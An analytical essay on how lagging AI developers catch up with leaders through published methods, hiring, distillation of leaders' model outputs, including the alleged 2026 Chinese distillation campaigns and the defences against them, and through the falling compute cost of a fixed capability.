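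Some of those developers had already been working on similar ideas, so it is hard to tell how much the announcement contributed. The record is clearer for AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It won CASP14, the field's regular blind competition, by a wide margin in late 2020, but DeepMind did not publish a full description until 15 July 2021. In the meantime, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold and published it the same day as DeepMind's description.

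The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design. AlphaFold 2 took in the sequences of related proteins, used attention (the mechanism by which a network relates distant parts of its input) and passed the result to a component whose output rotated with the molecule. DeepMind trained the whole system as a single network. The team didn't know the detailed design, the exact quantities DeepMind had trained the network to minimise, or the tricks that had made training work.

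RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but didn't match it. On the competition's proteins, it had an average TM-score of 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to values that Epoch AI read off a published chart. The TM-score measures how well a predicted shape agrees with the real one, with 100% for a perfect match. The missing details may not explain the whole gap, because Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold also trained with about half as much compute. The academics' laboratory had been predicting protein structures for more than two decades, and a team without that experience would probably have got less out of the same outline.

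OpenFold's developers later had DeepMind's full paper and its code for running the model, but not its training code. They wrote their own, trained a network from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. An outline was thus enough for a strong group to get most of the way to that accuracy in seven months, and the published details closed the remaining gap.

### What slows the transfer

Leading developers now publish much less than DeepMind did about AlphaFold 2. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its GPT-4 technical report in March 2023, and gave competition as one reason. It also hid o1's raw chain of reasoning from users, again partly for competitive reasons. A follower could see that the method worked but couldn't easily study the reasoning steps or train on them.

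Companies can't keep secrets in the same way from people who have worked for them, so they turn to the courts. A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals don't have it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to protect. Employees may take their general skills to a new job but not the secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential material about its Grok models before he left to join OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it was hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied.

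A federal judge in California dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described what its departing employees did but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to take anything or used what they took. This is hard for any company to show from outside, because the evidence is in the rival's training code.

Prosecutors have had more success where someone copied files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He took documents about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together while he was involved with technology companies in China. The law does much less to stop people from using what they remember. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining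 a competitor, so a researcher there can usually resign from one AI company and start at another straight away.

Some methods would be slow to spread even if nobody kept them secret, because they help only at large scale. Epoch AI cites the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an innovation whose advantage grows with training compute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method makes no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP and that its benefit doubles with each hundredfold increase in compute. It then cuts the compute needed by a factor of two at 10²² FLOP, four at 10²⁴ and eight at 10²⁶. A follower testing the method in small trials sees no benefit and drops it. If the follower knows that the leader relies on the method, it may keep going, but with a final run of 10²⁴ FLOP it gains a factor of four, while the leader gains a factor of eight at 10²⁶.

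Hugging Face's rule of discarding any change that hurts a small model has the same weakness. The rule saves money and worked well for the company's 3-billion-parameter model, but a developer following it would discard a method that hurts small models and helps very large ones. Only a developer that can afford large trials would discover such a method.

Even if followers fully understood a new model on the day of its release, they would still need time to train their own. Epoch AI allows three months for the training run, and the leader keeps improving during it.

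### Leaders learn from followers too

Epoch AI objects that leaders can copy too, and this is true of most of these channels, since large companies read the academic literature and hire from universities and smaller rivals. If a discovery makes the leader and the follower both twice as efficient, a leader with ten times the compute still has a tenfold advantage.

Leaders can also learn from followers. A developer with little compute has a strong reason to gamble on unusual designs that might save a lot of it, while a company about to start a very expensive training run may prefer designs it knows. DeepSeek, for example, produced GRPO and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. But Epoch AI notes that the Transformer, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Leaders therefore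 gain something from copying followers, but probably less than followers gain from copying them.

That asymmetry is the natural reply to Epoch AI's objection. Suppose the leader knows 100 useful methods and the follower knows 60, ten of which are new to the leader. If each learned everything the other knew, the leader would gain ten methods and the follower 50. If every method made training 2% more efficient, the leader would become about 1.2 times as efficient as before and the follower about 2.7 times. The follower would gain 2.2-fold on the leader, a large benefit but still far short of a tenfold difference in compute.

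The size of the effect depends on the invented 2%, and a single breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could be worth more than dozens of small methods. An exchange of this kind can at most bring the follower's knowledge level with the leader's. Epoch AI also cites an estimate from innovation economics in which a 10% rise in R&D at firms working on similar technology is associated with a 2–3% rise in a firm's own market value. If that relation held for much larger changes, ten times as much research by others would multiply the firm's value by 1.6 to 2. Market value is a poor proxy for training efficiency, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the estimate comes from other industries. Followers in AI can also pay to use the leader's finished model and train on its output, which had no equivalent in most of those industries.

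## Training on the leader's outputs

A follower usually distils a leader's model by sending it questions, collecting the answers and training its own model on them. Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026 several of them accused Chinese competitors of using the technique on a huge scale without permission.

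### Matching probabilities and copying answers

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out to make small networks behave like large ones that cost too much to run for many users. A network that sorts images gives each possible label a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, normally 1. A language model does the same with possible next tokens. Suppose a teacher is given "The cat sat on the" and scores "mat" 8, "sofa" 4 and "carrot" 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At a temperature of 4, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order is the same, but the higher temperature gives the student a much clearer signal that "sofa" is more plausible than "carrot". Ordinary training text would supply only the word "mat".

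The student trains to minimise

loss = (1 − w) × T² × [−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ] + w × [−log q(correct answer)],

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for option i and qᵢ the student's, both at the raised temperature. The second term uses a temperature of 1 and pulls the student towards the true answer, and its weight w is usually small. Raising the temperature weakens the first term's effect on training by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies it by T² to compensate. For a language model, developers average this loss over every position in the text.

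Hinton and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It could do this because it had learned from the large network's probabilities which images of other digits looked a little like a 3.

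Followers mostly use a simpler method, in which the teacher generates a complete answer and the student trains on that text with the same loss as in pretraining.

Epoch AI points out that calling this distillation stretches the original meaning of the word, but the two methods are closely related. If the teacher samples its tokens from its own probabilities, the average of −log q over many answers is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, the first term of the original loss at a temperature of 1. Training on enough answers therefore moves the student toward the same probabilities. But each answer shows only one token at each position, so the student needs many more answers than it would if it were given the probabilities directly.

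To match probabilities, a developer needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000, at every position in the text. It also helps if the teacher and student split text into the same tokens. A developer can get all this from its own models or an open-weight model, but companies that sell access to closed models normally return only text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A follower with only paid access is therefore mostly limited to copying answers. To copy a reasoning model, it also needs the intermediate steps, which leaders often hide.

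### Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models

The best public test of answer copying comes from DeepSeek, which used its own reasoning model as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers collected about 600,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems. They had a partly trained version of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only correct, readable solutions. They then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. The 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total.

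They then fine-tuned six open-weight models on this text for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Four of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
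|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
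| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came close to its teacher on all three tests. It also did much better than the same base model trained with reinforcement learning instead, scoring 25.6 points higher on AIME. For a model of this size, copying a strong teacher's solutions worked better than learning by trial and error.

Training the 32-billion-parameter model cost only about $4,000 to $6,000, at $2 per chip-hour. Two or three passes through the data, at six operations per parameter per token, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 2,000 to 3,000 chip-hours on H800s at 25% utilisation. Guo and colleagues put the cost of generating the examples at another $10,000. A follower that had to buy 4.3 billion tokens from a leader at, say, $25 per million would pay about $108,000, and more if it threw away wrong answers as DeepSeek did.

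But the student had already been through an expensive pretraining run. Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version. This is slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took, and over a thousand times more than the distillation. The result shows that a developer can add reasoning ability to a good base model for a few thousand dollars of computing, but the developer still has to train that base model or use somebody else's.

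Distillation also replaced a stage that had needed little compute. Guo and colleagues report that turning DeepSeek's base model into R1 cost $294,000 at rental prices, including the $10,000 for examples. That figure covers the successful runs but not the search for a method that worked. In terms of the cost identity, the students' developer saved little on R and perhaps a great deal on X, because it could use R1's solutions without knowing how to produce a model like R1.

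### How much compute distillation saves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation helps a developer with little compute. From the R1 students' scores, it estimated that distillation had reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Because the two figures differed so much, Epoch distrusted both and looked for models that did well on a broader range of tests.

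One was Olmo 3, which did better than the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers made many other improvements besides using distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Another comparison was between OpenAI's full-size models and its "mini" versions, which seem to have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time, but the smaller model does noticeably worse on some other tests.

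These examples measure different things. Training a model of the same size on one-sixth as many tokens cuts training compute sixfold. Using a quarter of the parameters cuts it fourfold only if the smaller model trains on no more text than the large one, and developers often train small models on more. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability several times, but not by enough to make up for a tenfold gap.

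Suppose the true factor is 3. The invented leader from the cost identity spent $80 million on exploration and $20 million on its final run. A follower that skips half the exploration and starts at once pays $60 million without distillation and about $47 million with it. Waiting a year at a catch-up rate of 3 would have saved the same amount. Most of the remaining $47 million is exploration, so distillation is worth much more to a follower if it also removes the need for experiments. The R1 result suggests that it can do this for some skills, but nobody has measured the size of the effect for a whole model.

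Leaders also distil their own models to make cheaper ones to sell, and they have better access than followers because they can match the original model's probabilities and see every reasoning step. But a leader training its best model has no stronger outside model to copy, so distillation favours followers more clearly than published methods or hiring do. Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute keep up.

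### What the student doesn't get

As students get smaller, they lose some abilities faster than others. In DeepSeek's experiment, the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 86% of the score of its teacher, R1, on MATH-500, a set of standard mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, gives four choices per question, so guessing scores 25%. R1 scored 46.5 points above that, and the student scored 8.8 points above it, less than a fifth of R1's advantage.

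The training data may explain part of this. Mathematics and code made up 92% of the tokens, and other science about 1%. The two smallest Qwen students also started from versions that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. A different mix of examples might have raised the GPQA scores, but a small network also has less room to store facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

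The experiment also illustrates why a distilled model's scores can overstate its general ability. A developer chooses which questions to send the teacher, and if most resemble problems in well-known tests, the student will improve most on those tests. OpenAI's mini models tend to do worse when a task depends on recalling facts. Guo and colleagues removed training text that overlapped word for word with test questions, but they acknowledge this wouldn't catch paraphrases. A buyer can therefore compare a follower's model with the leader's more reliably on tests that appeared after the follower collected its data, and on work unlike any test.

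Reinforcement learning is harder to replace for long tasks, such as fixing a fault in a large program. The teacher's transcripts mostly show successful attempts. When the student makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation no transcript covers and have to learn by trial and error how to recover. Researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues also expected reinforcement learning to improve their students substantially but left that work to others.

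A leader's model can also help with this stage by writing practice tasks and grading the student's attempts, which would otherwise take staff time or a separate grading model. But the follower still has to build the software environments in which the student practises and pay for the compute.

Distillation also can't begin until the teacher model is available. If the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in June, the follower has to wait five months to start collecting answers. A leader that sells its best model only to selected customers, or keeps it for internal use, can prevent followers from training on that model's outputs at all.

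### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI began drawing attention to unauthorised distillation in early 2025. The dispute grew in February 2026, when Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, each consisting of a request and a response. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms prohibited this use. It acknowledged that distillation is generally a legitimate method, so its complaint was about the lack of permission and the deception.

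According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Google also accused Chinese companies in February. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

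Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) gave larger figures and named more companies. The counts cover periods of different lengths, and all are minimums.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
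| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |

Lambert suggested that each of MiniMax's exchanges might involve around 10,000 tokens, in which case its 13 million exchanges would come to 130 billion tokens. He thought 100 billion could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. If the other companies' exchanges were as long, DeepSeek's 150,000 would come to 1.5 billion tokens, about a third of the R1 data set, and Alibaba's 151 million would come to 1.5 trillion, a tenth of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3.

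Not every exchange would have become training data, though. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers to those customers, and that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had. Some of the traffic was ordinary development work, such as Alibaba's use of Claude to help build its training systems. The counts are therefore better evidence of how much the companies used Claude than of how much Claude's answers improved their models.

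Anthropic is also the only source for these numbers. It says it identified each developer with high confidence from technical records of the requests, and sometimes from what other companies had seen. As the seller, it is well placed to know who was using Claude, but it can't see what happened inside a competitor's training run. It competes with the accused companies and cites the campaigns to argue for US limits on chip exports. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by an American think tank that treats the campaigns as a serious threat, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts.

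The US government has backed the accusations. In September, three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said that it had significantly cut their costs and development times.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to US accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model released in July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the statement as flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The two claims are compatible if Chinese developers distil only their own models or each other's, but together they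 make an awkward defence.

In DeepSeek's own paper, Guo and colleagues state that V3's pretraining data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that the company did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models to the final part of pretraining. They also say that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3 may have acquired some of their knowledge indirectly. These statements don't settle the dispute, because the American allegations are largely about reasoning ability, which developers mostly add in post-training. Because the web now contains answers written by models, almost any developer that trains on recent web text is doing a little distillation, whether it intends to or not.

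### How leaders protect their outputs

Leaders can try to keep competitors from getting access to their models, or make the outputs less useful for training. To control access, Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike and for requests concentrated on a few valuable skills. Detection depends on such patterns because a single programming request looks much the same whether it comes from a student or a competitor. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, bans the accounts behind them and can ask users to prove their identity. It also shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud companies, since a follower that loses access to one strong model might learn nearly as much from another.

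Reasoning text is the most valuable output to protect, because DeepSeek's student models learned from complete worked solutions. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, which Anthropic says makes the transcripts less useful for training another model. Anthropic also encrypts the original reasoning and has restricted how new accounts can change the conversation around it.

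These defences inconvenience paying customers. Developers who use Claude in their own products may want to see its full reasoning to find out why an answer went wrong, and honest users may have to verify their identity. Anthropic says it wants to make outputs less valuable for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. These aims partly conflict, because a clear, complete and correct answer is useful both to a customer and as training data.

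### What happens when followers go without

We cannot tell from the number of exchanges or a follower's test scores how good its model would have been without distillation. SCSP makes this point about the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, which good engineering could also explain. Better evidence would come from a developer that chose not to distil or could no longer do so.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, may be a developer of the first kind. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, relays a report by The Information that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred his researchers from training on competitors' outputs and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic hasn't accused ByteDance of distillation, and models from several smaller Chinese companies that it did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance's.

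This fits the view that distillation gives followers a real advantage. ByteDance's decision also came years before the US threatened sanctions, so it was probably not a response to them. But one company falling behind is weak evidence, because ByteDance differs from its competitors in many other ways. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro model performs relatively poorly for its training compute, which could be a result of the ban or of worse engineering. Outsiders also can't easily check whether every research team obeyed the ban, and the fact that Anthropic hasn't publicly linked ByteDance to a distillation campaign doesn't prove that they did.

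Z.ai may be an example of a developer that lost access. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 26 November 2026) reported that the company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had fallen behind schedule. One of two anonymous sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that new US limits on chip access could push the release into 2027.

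Z.ai's case is more direct evidence than ByteDance's because it concerns a change during one company's project. If the source is right, at least one strong follower had counted on a leader's outputs and couldn't quickly replace them. But the report rests on one person's account, to which Z.ai did not immediately respond, and it doesn't include an estimate of how much of the delay came from the safeguards. GLM-5.5 was also unusually ambitious. It had about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai had been building on, and a jump that large can easily delay a project on its own.

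The company also kept releasing models. Three days before the report, it released GLM-5.4, which is based on its existing 750-billion-parameter model. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

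## How the cost of a fixed capability falls with time

Building a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, even for a developer that doesn't copy competitors, because researchers publish better methods, public training text improves, and chips do more work per dollar. A follower that can't train on a leader's outputs can therefore still lower its costs by waiting.

### Better methods, better text and cheaper chips

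Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better software as a shift in the curve relating training compute to ability that lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute, or greater ability with the same compute. Better software in this sense includes better training data.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contributions of training text and training recipe separately. They took an openly published recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. At a budget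 of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text cut the compute needed 12-fold and the newer recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han think the 3.7-fold figure understates the value of the newer recipes, because many of the changes stop large runs from breaking down, which small runs rarely do.

The catch-up rate g from the cost identity is the factor by which such savings reduce the compute needed for a fixed ability each year. That compute halves every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, which is about eight months if g is 3, three months if g is 16 and two months if g is 60. Chip prices affect the dollar cost separately. If operations per dollar rise 1.4-fold each year and g is 3, the dollar cost of a final run falls 4.2-fold a year.

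Frontier progress, unlike catch-up, concerns how fast the best models improve and how much of that improvement would remain if compute stayed constant. Researchers can't observe the latter directly, because they would need to know how well old methods would have worked with today's compute. They can observe catch-up by comparing finished models. Catch-up may also be faster than frontier progress, since later developers know the goal is reachable and can learn from stronger models.

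The frontier can therefore speed up without any change in g. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. On this measure, the leader is improving about seven times as fast as before. But the figures don't include how much compute each model used, or what it later cost anyone else to reach the same level.

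Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model ability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At 25% utilisation and $2 per H800-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $220 million. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A follower saves less money by waiting if the leader's final run is already cheap.

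### GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, estimated that the original training run cost about $43,000, based on using 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week at $8 an hour each. In July 2024 he reproduced the model in 24 hours on eight H100 chips for $672. In early 2026 his nanochat project reached GPT-2's level in about three hours on the same kind of machine, for about $73. The cost had fallen almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

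Both reproductions used eight H100s, so hardware explains little of the difference between them. The running time fell eightfold in about 18 months, or fourfold a year, while the hourly price of the machine fell only from $28 to about $24. Nearly all the saving came from better training text, changes to the network and faster code. But Karpathy judged the later model by its combined score on 22 tests and tuned the recipe to reach that score quickly, so the model may not match GPT-2 on every task.

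The split between hardware and methods is less certain for the whole period since 2019. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) takes Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, to mean a 32-fold gain over ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, hardware would account for about 11-fold of the fall in GPT-2's cost, leaving 52-fold for methods, or 1.8-fold a year. Patel and Han measured a slightly slower rate for methods, 1.57-fold a year, when they updated the recipe and the text together. That is about 23-fold over seven years, which would leave 25-fold for chips, rental prices and code that keeps the chips busier.

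On either split, methods improved less than twofold a year at this scale, well below most estimates of g for larger models. The prices also cover only final runs, so the $73 leaves out the trial runs Karpathy made to find his recipe. He could also draw on OpenAI's description of GPT-2 and seven years of later research.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

By the usual estimate, the pretraining compute a language model needs to reach a fixed capability falls about threefold a year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used data on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and measured capability by how well a model predicts text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also lists a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate derived from the prices of running models. The agreement between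 these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the price of running a model and the compute needed to train one can change independently.

Estimates that measure capability by how well a model predicts text also miss what post-training adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, as 机器之心 notes, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. An estimate based on loss alone would show almost no progress between them.

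Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability from test scores instead. Any single test soon becomes too easy, so they placed 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale, on which GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. This gave an average k of 0.168. For models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of

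exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimated yearly fall depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold fall, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a 20-fold fall, because a lower k attributes less of an improvement to compute and more to methods. Ho and colleagues' full range for the yearly fall is 1- to 50-fold. They also looked directly for later models that had matched earlier ones with less compute. This gave yearly falls from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about ten, but they considered the method quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 240-million-fold fall if extended over a year.

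The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, used the direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index of ten tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. For each of a series of scores, it picks out every model that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through those records. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median yearly fall in the training compute needed was 16-fold, and an average using the author's own weights was close to 60-fold.

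Two of Alibaba's models served as a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run, so some of the expense moved from training to use. Alibaba was also building on its own earlier work, which is easier than catching up with another company.

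Other problems probably push MIRI's figures up:

- Some of the models that first reached a score were wasteful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3, scored in the same range and apparently took far less compute, though training methods can't have improved that much in a week. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the higher figure drops from 57 to 44, but the median stays at 16.
- The rate varies enormously between scores, from about 2 to about 30,000. Leaving out the single score with the highest rate would cut the weighted average from 57 to about 25.
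- Looking for the lowest compute at each score favours models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated. Overestimates for the first model to reach a score have a similar effect, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind Claude.
- Developers have had longer to train newer models for the tasks in current tests.

MIRI's best guess, which allows for much of this, is a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. A critic who raised several of these objections still thought threefold was too low for catch-up, and expected a 13-fold fall over the next year at the level of one DeepSeek model. The two sides therefore disagreed more about the method than about the likely rate.

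The price of running a model of fixed ability has also fallen quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens models used on standard tests by the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. It fell about threefold a year when they looked only at open-weight models, where competition leaves sellers little profit, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

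This fall in running price isn't an estimate of g, because a developer can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. For example, training a small model on far more text than usual can lower the running price while raising training compute. The cost of running the best models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each new generation was larger or wrote longer answers.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
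|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute to predict text equally well | 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Training compute for a fixed test score, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed ability, leaving out models known to be distilled | from 2023 | about 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Lowest training compute of any model reaching a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
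| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Price of running a model to a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The rates in the table are averages, but some methods save a large share of compute in big runs and hardly any in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for this pattern by training Transformers alongside LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

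They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that size, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer cuts the compute needed about 352-fold, and DeepMind's rule for balancing model size against training text cuts it another 3.7-fold. All the other improvements they counted together cut it about 2.6-fold, for a total reduction of about 3,360-fold since 2012. In small runs, the total was under 100-fold, even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested.

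This is a long extrapolation, since their largest models had under 30 million parameters, but their two large gains still account for most of the total if the measured difference between the curves is off by a quarter in either direction. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also considered whether new methods help more at larger scale and judged the effect negligible, but it did so by fitting curves to past models that differed in many ways at once, while Gundlach and colleagues trained the competing designs under matched conditions. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test the question and assumed that methods help equally at every scale.

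*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms raise ability only while a developer has enough training compute to use them. Once a small developer reaches that limit, it gains nothing from further discoveries, even if it knows all of them. The real effect is surely milder, but limited compute still reduces how much a small developer gains from better algorithms.

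Waiting is therefore less valuable for a university group or a hobbyist than the headline rates suggest. In runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law. This matters less for companies such as DeepSeek, whose V3 pretraining took about 250 times the 2023 budget in the extrapolation, well within the range where the largest known gains apply.

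Scale-dependent gains also make past savings a poor guide to how much a developer will save by waiting another year. Every serious developer already uses the Transformer, so nobody can get that 352-fold saving again. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the starting point matters with a series of ever larger Transformers that use only part of their parameters for each token. Compared with an LSTM, these models become about 63% more efficient each year because their budgets grow. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, they stay twice as efficient throughout.

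### Counting the same saving twice

Even within one experiment, separate savings can overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual improvements to their small models and got 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Patel and Han's savings also overlap. The separate gains of 12-fold from text and 3.7-fold from recipes multiply to 44-fold, but their joint rate of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years.

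The overlap between s and g in the cost identity is the same problem on a larger scale. MIRI's rates come from models that companies built, often with the help of published recipes, experienced staff and other models' outputs. This makes sense for a study of catch-up, because future followers will have similar help. But anyone who starts from a 20-fold rate and then lowers the cost further for distillation or shared know-how is counting some of that help twice.

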